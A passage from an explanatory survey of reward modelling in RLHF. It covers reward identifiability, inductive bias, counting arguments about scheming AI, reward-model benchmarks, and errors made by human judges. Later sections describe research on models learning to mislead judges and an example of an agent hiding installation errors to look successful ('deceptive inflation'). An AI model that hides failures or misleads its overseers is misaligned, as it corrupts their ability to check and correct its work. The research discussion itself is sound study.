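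Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined in a known environment. In the table, "noisy" means that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to returns. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between attempts with different starting states, so the potential must be the same at every start. Ordinary reward modelling only compares replies to the same prompt, so the constants can differ between prompts.

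| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of any stretches | Rewards for impossible steps, the overall scale and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of step rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
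| Choices between gambles over complete attempts | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete attempts, plus the overall scale | Yes |

Comparing any two stretches of behaviour is informative because it includes comparing a single step with an empty stretch, whose return is zero. If people choose the step with probability $p$, its reward is $\log(p/(1-p))$, with no undetermined constant. However, it is hard to imagine asking annotators whether they prefer one step to nothing.

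Even noiseless comparisons between outcomes can leave the best action undetermined when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a software fix is equally likely to work or to break a website, and leaving the site alone is better than breaking it but worse than a fix that works. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 for breaking the site, leaving it alone and fixing it give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 1 and 5, so comparing the outcomes can't distinguish them. With the first set, attempting the fix has an expected reward of 0.75, so the agent should leave the site alone. With the second, the expected reward is 2.5, so it should attempt the fix. Asking people about the gamble itself can settle which rewards are right. If they would attempt the fix when its chance of working is above 20% but not when it is below, then, with breaking the site worth 0, a successful fix must be worth five times as much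 as leaving the site alone.

### Moving to a new environment

A reward function that is good enough in one environment may fail in another. Skalse and colleagues' strongest result on this concerns data that reveal only how good each action is on average, such as demonstrations of expert behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome G or H with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for both outcomes has the same average as one that gives 11 for G and −9 for H, so these data can't distinguish them. If G occurs 90% of the time in a new environment, the first still averages 1, but the second averages 9.

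If a new environment changes the probabilities of some actions' outcomes, then for any average rewards one picks for those actions, there is provably a reward function that produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome of the step.

Comparisons of attempts avoid this problem, because annotators see which outcome occurred and can prefer G to H. But they don't determine the reward for steps that were impossible during training. Suppose the coding agent moves to an environment where it can stop after writing tests, and the learned reward happens to give stopping a score of 0. Testing and then stopping earns nothing under the original reward, but under the reshaped reward it earns 9, as much as submitting a tested program, so the agent has no reason to submit one. Skalse and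 colleagues say that when the reachable states are very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

### Asking for more than a choice

One remedy is to ask about replies individually. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, do this for a model in which people's judgements of each reply follow a normal distribution with its own mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

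$$F\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

When the standard deviations are learned too, comparisons leave the scale undetermined as well as the level, because doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change the probability of any comparison's outcome. Bradley-Terry determines the scale only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

Fang and colleagues add two anchor questions, which ask whether a reply's quality reaches a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If the proportions answering yes are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = F^{-1}(q_k)$, then

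$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 1. If 97.7% of judgements put a reply above the lower threshold and 84.1% put it above the higher one, then $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the reply's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the proportions are 69.1% and 50%, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would give only one equation for these two unknowns.

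The method requires the normal distribution to be correct and each threshold to mean the same thing for every prompt. If people judge legal answers more strictly than recipes, the constant for each prompt is again undetermined. In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, with thresholds set at two quantiles of their scores. If the existing reward model learned only from comparisons, the level of its scores for each prompt was already arbitrary.

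Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Accuracy was 71.7% with Bradley-Terry and up to 82.1% with anchors. The benchmark measures only which of two replies scores higher, which doesn't depend on the level, so the gain may come mainly from the extra judgements made by capable models. In a simulation with known rewards, the method recovered both means and variances, which is better evidence for the anchors themselves. Their error bound also depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets, so collecting more comparisons cannot make up for having too few anchor labels.

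Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly annotators preferred one reply to another by asking how much they would pay to replace one with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 answers, and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing a reply. In one answer, an annotator valued replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper explanation of data structures at 6.34, while in another, a more formal definition of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

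Annotators can also state how much they would pay to get one reply instead of another. With enough of this data to cover every prompt and pair of replies, fitting reward gaps to the stated amounts and maximising the average learned reward provably selects the most preferred model available. The proof assumes that value is proportional to money, and the annotators only stated amounts without paying them. The amounts also depend only on the difference between two replies, so they help with trade-offs between prompts but don't determine the overall level of reward for each prompt. An application that filters replies by a threshold would also need anchors to set that level.

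A model trained on payments had 56% less squared error on held-out payments than one trained on choices. This difference is partly expected, since only the first model learned to predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley-Terry is wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. The payment distribution is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, which assumes logistic noise in judgements of a single pair but doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary from pair to pair.

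Developers may be able to estimate preference strength from how quickly annotators choose, without asking extra questions. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. The method assumes only that an annotator's faster choices reflect stronger preferences, so it needs no formula relating time to strength. In tests with simulated response times, it matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data. But real response times, like vote shares, may reflect how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters, since people can spot a trivial spelling mistake very quickly.

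## Which of the fitting reward functions training picks

Suppose in every comparison developers collect, the reply people tend to prefer is both more accurate and longer than the other. A reward function that favors accuracy and one that favors length then fit the votes equally well. Adding comparisons between short accurate replies and long inaccurate ones would remove this ambiguity, though not the free constant for each prompt. Without such comparisons, the function training picks depends on the network's inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture, starting point and training method to favor some fitting functions over others.

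A reward with only two weights is enough to show this. Let

$$r = w_a \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_l \cdot \text{length}$$

and suppose the better reply is always ahead by 1 on both features and wins 73% of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that vote share means a reward gap of 1, so every pair of weights with $w_a + w_l = 1$ fits the votes equally well. Weights of 1 and 0 reward only accuracy, and weights of 0 and 1 reward only length. Weights of −2 and 3 fit too, although they penalise accuracy.

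Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero raises them at the same rate and stops at 0.5 each. The model then scores a short accurate reply and a long inaccurate one equally. If the network instead represents length three times as strongly, so that the better reply is ahead by 3 on that feature, the length weight grows three times as fast, and training ends with weights of 0.1 for accuracy and 0.3 for length. Length accounts for nine tenths of the better reply's lead in reward, and the model scores the long inaccurate reply 0.8 higher than the short accurate one.

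The starting weights also affect the result. If the features are equally strong and the weights start at 0.6 for accuracy and 0 for length, training ends at 0.8 and 0.2, and the short accurate reply wins by 0.6. Ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind is identical in all three cases, so the usual test of a reward model wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Networks that can fit noise still generalise

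Real networks have far more freedom than two weights, and researchers once expected that freedom to make them perform badly on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment that trained several standard networks on an image dataset whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new images. With the original labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones.

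*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was puzzling. The networks had fit the random labels, which ruled out one explanation for the success of large networks, that despite their many parameters they could in effect compute only simple functions. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, didn't explain the success either, because the networks could generalise without it.

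So a network's ability to fit anything doesn't mean it will generalise badly. The two runs used the same architecture and training method and differed only in their labels. When the labels followed a real pattern, training found a function that also worked on new images. This is encouraging for reward models, which can also fit random votes. But accuracy and length are both real patterns in the example above, and the experiment gives no reason to expect training to find one rather than the other.

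### The counting argument

One pessimistic argument is that training will probably find an unintended function, because few of the functions that fit the training data match the intended one. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* contains a prominent version of this argument, about AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Very many goals could motivate such a system, while a system that behaves well for its own sake needs quite specific goals. The conclusion is that, other things equal, we should expect the first kind.

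In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit the training data. A function picked at random from these would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, or one in 20,000. Yet trained networks generalise to new problems, and wider networks, which can represent more bad functions, usually generalise better.

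A network can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data, as shown by work from Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. Goldstein's group added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set but less than 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training fitted the training set perfectly and scored 98.5% on the test set. The bad networks were often close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary training didn't end up at them.

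Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random line drawn across a circle and an equilateral triangle with its corners on that circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is not defined until someone specifies the random process. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

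Defenders of counting arguments, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that one should count the ways of implementing a function, not the functions. Suppose a program has 100 bits. A rule that needs only 10 of them leaves 90 free, so $2^{90}$ programs compute it, while only $2^{40}$ programs compute a rule that needs 60. Simple rules then account for most of the count, so the argument no longer implies that networks will memorise their data.

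The revised count is still worrying for reward models, because the simplest rule that fits may not be the intended one. "Count the words" is a very short rule, while checking accuracy requires knowledge of the world. Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is ambiguous and that how networks actually behave is what matters. They cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, which is consistent with the low sensitivity of randomly initialised transformers described earlier. They take this as a reason to doubt that networks will learn to scheme. But the same bias may favour rewarding length over accuracy, because inserting "not" into a reply can make it false while hardly changing its length.

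The overfitting example also compares a real pattern with arbitrary behaviour on new inputs. Accuracy and length are both real patterns that predict new votes as long as the new replies resemble the old ones. Training avoids arbitrary functions, which is evidence that it has a strong bias, but we need other evidence to know which of the two patterns the bias favours.

Belrose and Pope consider a case of this kind from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and where nearly all the dots are flies, nothing in its evolution distinguishes the goal of catching flies from the goal of catching dots. They answer that the distinction doesn't matter if the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That is a good answer for a system whose inputs stay the same, but a weaker one for a reward model, because training a policy to score highly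 will push it toward long but inaccurate replies if those score well.

Counting therefore gives little guidance about which reward function training will pick. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* allows that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train systems. In the discussion of that post, its author compares AI systems to animals. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Researchers have to study trained reward models to learn which rewards training produces.

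### Two ways to read a reward from the same network

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates inductive bias in reward models by comparing two kinds that start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, adds a layer that takes a weighted sum of the features $\phi(x,y)$. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the quantity in the DPO loss, so a reply scores highly if training has made the language model more likely to write it.

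In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, then tested them on paraphrases of the replies. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly, even for new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always preferred the replies that disagreed.

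An analysis of single training steps suggests why. Suppose the language model's features stay fixed. After a step on a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$, an explicit model's score for an unseen reply $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The replies affect this only through their features. If a paraphrase has nearly the same features as the preferred reply, its score rises too, even if the two share no words.

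An implicit model behaves differently. Suppose replies are one word long and people prefer "yes" to "no". The gap between the log-probabilities of these two words depends on only two sets of output weights, one for each word, so training changes only those. The gap between "sure" and "never" therefore stays at its starting value. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model ranks such unseen words no better than chance, however well the features encode their meaning. With longer replies, it can do worse than chance, because words that could fill the same place share a fixed total probability, so making one wording more likely can make its paraphrase less likely.

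Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds on real datasets. They started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and updated all the weights. The table gives their average ranking accuracy. UltraFeedback is a dataset of general conversations, and RewardMATH is a dataset of mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New comparisons of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
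| UltraFeedback | The same replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New comparisons of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better with new wording. But among models trained on conversation, the implicit ones were about 10 points more accurate at judging mathematics and code, so neither bias is best in every case. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the implicit models' advantage to future work. On RewardMATH, the two kinds were equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but their accuracy differed by 47 points on mathematics from another source. A developer who checked only familiar comparisons would have had no reason to choose between them.

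Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good replies, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a network of points, visiting each point once and returning to the start. Such routes are easy to check but are believed to be hard to find in general. On new puzzles, the implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, yet they couldn't produce a single correct route. The need to learn to write good replies therefore doesn't explain why implicit models do worse.

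### What pretraining contributes

The explicit models handled paraphrases well because the original language models already gave similar features to replies with similar meanings. This supports the optimistic view that a language model trained on a great deal of human writing may already represent concepts such as honesty and harm, so that a modest number of comparisons only has to identify the right ones. The intended reward might then be a simple function of the network's features, even though it is a very complicated function of the text.

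In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested part of this idea. They asked people to rate how ethical 50 briefly described actions were, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", on a scale from 0 to 100. Other people rated how similar the actions were to each other. A simple learning program then tried 25 of the actions, received noisy versions of the ethics ratings as rewards, and chose among the other 25 without further feedback. It predicted the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones, so its predictions depended on how it measured similarity.

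With human similarity judgements, the program's choices among the new actions had an average rating of 71, and about 18 in 1,000 had a rating below 50. Wynn and colleagues also tried a measure that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. By this measure, stealing a quarter is much like wearing a scary costume to a costume party. The average rating fell to 52, and about 438 choices in 1,000 had a rating below 50. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based measure did better while the program was learning, with an average of 80 against 70 for the human judgements. The representation affects which rewards are easy to learn, and human-like representations helped with the ones people care about.

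Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with similarity measures from 20 language models. The more closely a model's measure matched human judgements, the better the program did on new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for ethics. The correlation was also positive for eight of the nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and compassion. The exception was how difficult an action is, which may vary more from person to person.

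These results show that good representations help, but the models' own representations were only moderately human-like. Their similarity measures correlated with human judgements at between 0.06 and 0.40, with GPT-4, now an old model, scoring highest. The program also learned from direct ratings of 25 simple actions, which is much easier than learning from comparisons of long replies.

A language model that represents accuracy also represents length, tone and formatting. Good features make the intended reward function easier to learn, but they may also make other reward functions that fit the data easier to learn. In the two-weight example, the outcome depended on how strongly the network represented each feature and on the weights' initial values, and pretraining can influence both.

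Some of that influence is due to chance. *Helping or Herding?* also examined reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with similar accuracy on familiar comparisons could score a trained policy's replies quite differently. The scores differed more when the pretraining seed varied than when only the seed for fitting the comparisons did. Two developers could therefore use the same training method and data and get different reward functions.

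### What trained reward models actually reward

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured which features an existing small, open reward model had learned to reward. The researchers used a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models more helpful and harmless. They tested two versions of the reward model, one trained only on other datasets and one also trained on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for the two intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to a text's score when the others stayed the same.

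Training on Anthropic's comparisons moved the reward in the intended direction. Harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquent texts still got a bonus, though it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. When Revel and colleagues rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the reward model's scores often matched people's preferences less closely.

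It is hard to say how much of the eloquence bonus is a mistake. Eloquent replies may also be clearer, which people could reasonably want. Part of the bonus may also come from features the regression leaves out. If eloquent replies tend to be more accurate and accuracy isn't on the list, the estimated bonus for eloquence will include some of the effect of accuracy.

The reward model's preference matched the human choice in 74% of the comparisons, up from 57% before the extra training. Revel and colleagues call the other 26% "alignment resistance", but that figure alone doesn't show that the model learned the wrong reward. In the bread example, even the intended reward would conflict with 27% of the votes between replies A and B, because people's choices vary. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements matched the human choice in only 34% of the comparisons where the reward model differed from it both before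 and after training, compared with 86% of those where the reward model matched it both times. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the labels.

### Separating relevant features from spurious ones

If developers know that length is a problem, they can correct for it directly, for example by training separate components for length and quality. They can't do this for features nobody has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that doesn't need a list of spurious features.

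CausalRM divides the language model's features into a reward part and a leftover part, and computes the score from the reward part alone. Four pressures shape the division:

- The reward part must predict people's choices.
- A penalty limits how much information the reward part can carry.
- An extra network tries to predict people's choices from the leftover part, and training adjusts the division to make that network fail.
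- The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original features.

Yang and colleagues tested the method by planting a spurious feature in a dataset of conversations. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time, so a reward model could predict many of the choices from the phrase alone. In the test data, preferred and rejected replies were equally likely to have the phrase, so it no longer predicted which reply was preferred.

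An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was right in 59.2% of these test comparisons, against 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data. CausalRM was right in 70.6% and 72.3%, respectively. On conversations from other datasets, the ordinary model lost 5.8 points and CausalRM lost 1.1. In a separate test on mathematical solutions, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, while the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, so a length bias can evidently favor either longer or shorter answers.

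These results are good, but it's unclear from CausalRM's training objective how the method could distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one. If length predicts people's choices, the extra network can use any trace of length in the leftover part to predict them. This pushes training to move length into the reward part, where it doesn't belong. The limit on information encourages the reward part to drop whatever is redundant. But when accuracy and length always go together, each is redundant given the other, and length may take less information to keep. CausalRM therefore might not work as well on a feature that always accompanies quality as it did on the planted phrase.

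More varied data is a more reliable way to separate the two. The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay mentions a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. The system then learned to go for the coin, although some strange rule could also have fitted both kinds of game.

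The same remedy works in the two-weight example, though slowly. Suppose 2% of the comparisons set a short accurate reply against a long inaccurate one, and people choose the accurate one 73% of the time. Weights of 1 for accuracy and 0 for length are now the only best fit. But only these comparisons give gradient descent information about the difference between the weights, so it corrects that difference roughly 49 times as slowly as it learns their sum. A developer who makes a single pass through the data may stop long before the length weight reaches zero. The remedy also requires someone to suspect length, or to collect replies so varied that no spurious feature always accompanies quality.

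## When the labels come from a fallible judge

A preference label records what a judge chose, and judges make mistakes. Since nobody observes the intended reward, those mistakes are hard to spot.

Random mistakes do little harm if there are enough votes. Suppose annotators press the wrong button in 10% of the votes on the bread question. A's share of the votes falls from 73% to 68% against B and from 88% to 80% against C. Training then infers gaps of 0.78 and 1.42 instead of 1 and 2, but it still ranks the replies correctly.

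Now suppose that the annotators can't check the facts, and that C's friendly tone makes it seem 3 points better than it is. To them, A, B and C seem worth 2, 1 and 3 points, so they choose C over A 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes perfectly, and collecting more of them only makes the fitted model more likely to rank C, the wrong answer, first.

A more expressive network fits such errors more closely. Suppose half the comparisons concern recipes and half concern medicine, and each sets a curt correct answer against a friendly wrong one. Annotators choose the correct answer 95% of the time for recipes but only 27% of the time for medicine. A simple reward model that ignores the topic has to use the same reward gap between correct and wrong answers for both, and the best fit favours the correct answer by 0.45. A more expressive model can fit each topic separately, favouring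 the correct answer by 3 for recipes and the wrong answer by 1 for medicine. It correctly predicts 84% of new annotator choices, against 61% for the simple model, but it prefers the wrong medical answer. The simple model was right about medicine only by luck, because it would have preferred the wrong answer on both topics if three quarters of the comparisons had been medical.

### How often judges are wrong

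Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured judges' errors on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 people were given a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

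The table gives the error rates before and after RLHF training of the model that wrote the arguments or programs. A false positive is a wrong output that the judge accepted as correct.

| Task and reward used in training | Errors before | Errors after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
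| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges made many errors even before RLHF, when a coin toss would have been wrong half the time. In programming, they seem to have shared many of these errors. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the verdicts had only correctness in common, the correlation between judges would be about $0.49^2 = 0.24$. The judges usually relied on two or three simple tests, and passing the two easiest tests predicted their verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59. Averaging over more such judges would remove their individual errors but not the errors they share from relying on easy tests.

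After RLHF, the share of outputs that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

That conclusion now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading experiment used passages cut very short during training. For about 86–88% of the questions, the model received too little text to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design.

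Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

The increases in the table are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The error rates before RLHF are more informative, because the judges could read the passage and were still wrong about 40% of the time. Those judges were hurried and their tasks were difficult, so error rates may be much lower in other labelling work. The flawed reward models also illustrate a limit on expressive power, since no network, however large, can score correctness if its input leaves out the evidence.

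### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Developers could correct mistaken choices if they knew which ones were mistaken, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone can't show this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

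Suppose a judge always picks the more accurate reply. Here are two explanations:

- The reward is accuracy, and the judge picks the reply with the higher reward.
- The reward is inaccuracy, and the judge picks the reply with the lower reward.

The two explanations predict the same choice in every comparison. But a system that maximised the reward in the second explanation would write the least accurate replies it could.

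Earlier, votes appeared to rule out the negated reward, but only on the assumption that people usually choose the better reply. If the chance of choosing $y_1$ is $\sigma\big(\beta(r_1 - r_2)\big)$, where $\beta$ now measures how reliably the judge chooses the better reply, then reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model excludes the reversed version only because it sets $\beta$ to 1.

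Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour. So even knowing exactly how a person would act in every situation would not rule out any reward function. This ambiguity is much worse than the one left by perfect labels, which is a harmless arbitrary constant added to the reward for each prompt.

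Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out the perverse judge. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. By this measure the perverse judge is about as simple as the sensible one, since reversing two signs takes only a few extra characters.

Some useless explanations are simpler still. One gives every outcome a reward of zero and uses a planner that just reproduces the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so nothing the person does counts as a mistake. A program for either needs little more than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward must produce the behaviour.

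A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they don't prove it and call it a conjecture.

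Simplicity still can't separate a reward from its opposite, because a minus sign is short in any ordinary programming language. Program length does depend on the language, and one could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. But it would be odd to choose that language for that reason without already knowing the right explanation.

The perverse judge is unlikely, but milder versions of the problem are realistic. In the medical example, people may value friendliness above accuracy, or they may want accuracy but fail to recognise it, and their votes would be the same in both cases.

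People can tell mistakes from preferences in everyday life, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. For instance, developers could assume that people's choices are closer to what they want after an expert has explained the facts. If most people switch to the correct medical answer after the explanation, the developers can treat the earlier votes as mistakes.

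Such assumptions can single out one reward function, but the original votes can't show whether the assumptions are right. In the bread example, the annotators saw the three replies as worth 2, 1 and 3. A developer who assumes that the third reply's friendly tone inflated its score by 3 points recovers the intended 2, 1 and 0. One who assumes 1 point gets 2, 1 and 2, so the friendly but wrong reply ties for best. And if people really do value the friendly reply at 3, both developers have subtracted something that people wanted. All these accounts fit the votes equally well, and more data from the same judges would only make a developer more confident in whichever one they had assumed.

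### Judges who see only part of what happened

A mistake should be easier to correct when its cause is known. One common cause is that the judge doesn't see everything the AI system did. An assistant may read web pages that its user never opens, or run commands whose output nobody reads. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study judges who are ideal except for this limited view. The judge sees some observations, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and then chooses between two attempts by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the return they expect from each.

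In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to install software and can add a command that hides any error message. The numbers in the table are illustrative. When the log is empty, the judge assigns probability 1/4 to a hidden failure and 3/4 to no attempt.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success | 10 | 10 |
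| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −8 | −2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −2 |

If installation works half the time, an agent that shows errors has an average return of 2.5, which the judge estimates correctly. An agent that hides errors has an average return of 1, but the judge estimates it at 4. Standard RLHF learns from the judge's estimates, so it trains the agent to hide errors. Showing errors gets the higher estimate only if the judge thinks more than 62.5% of empty logs conceal a failure.

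Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a truly optimal one if it looks better to the judge and, on average, leads the judge to overestimate it more.

The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the judge's underestimation but earns less true return. Suppose a successful installation that leaves an empty log is worth 10, and one that leaves a long, tedious log is worth 8. A judge who thinks only half of empty logs mean success, and the rest mean no attempt, values an empty log at 5, so RLHF will teach the agent to produce the tedious log. Too much trust in empty logs is also harmful. In Lang and colleagues' version of this example, installation sometimes fails with a visible error. If the judge trusts empty logs enough, the agent learns not to attempt the installation, because doing nothing looks like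 success and carries no risk of an error message.

They prove that, when each outcome always produces the same observations, at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong in this setting. The main step is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent average return, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ its average over- and underestimation. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

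Suppose the policy that looks best to the judge is not actually the best one. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. It therefore has more overestimation ($E^+$), which is called deceptive inflation, or less underestimation ($E^-$), which is called overjustification. The argument also covers DPO.

### Correcting for what the judge believes

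Suppose developers know what the judge believes after seeing each log. They can then look for true returns that would lead such a judge to make the observed choices. Lang and colleagues work out exactly what remains undetermined. Let the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ hold the judge's beliefs, with one row for each possible set of observations, so that $\mathbf{B}G$ lists the returns the judge expects. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up step-by-step rewards into returns. With unlimited comparisons, a return function $\tilde G$ fits as well as the true one, $G$, if and only if

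$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

where $c$ is a constant. The condition on $G'$ has two parts. The change must average to zero under the judge's beliefs after every observation, and some reward function must be able to produce it.

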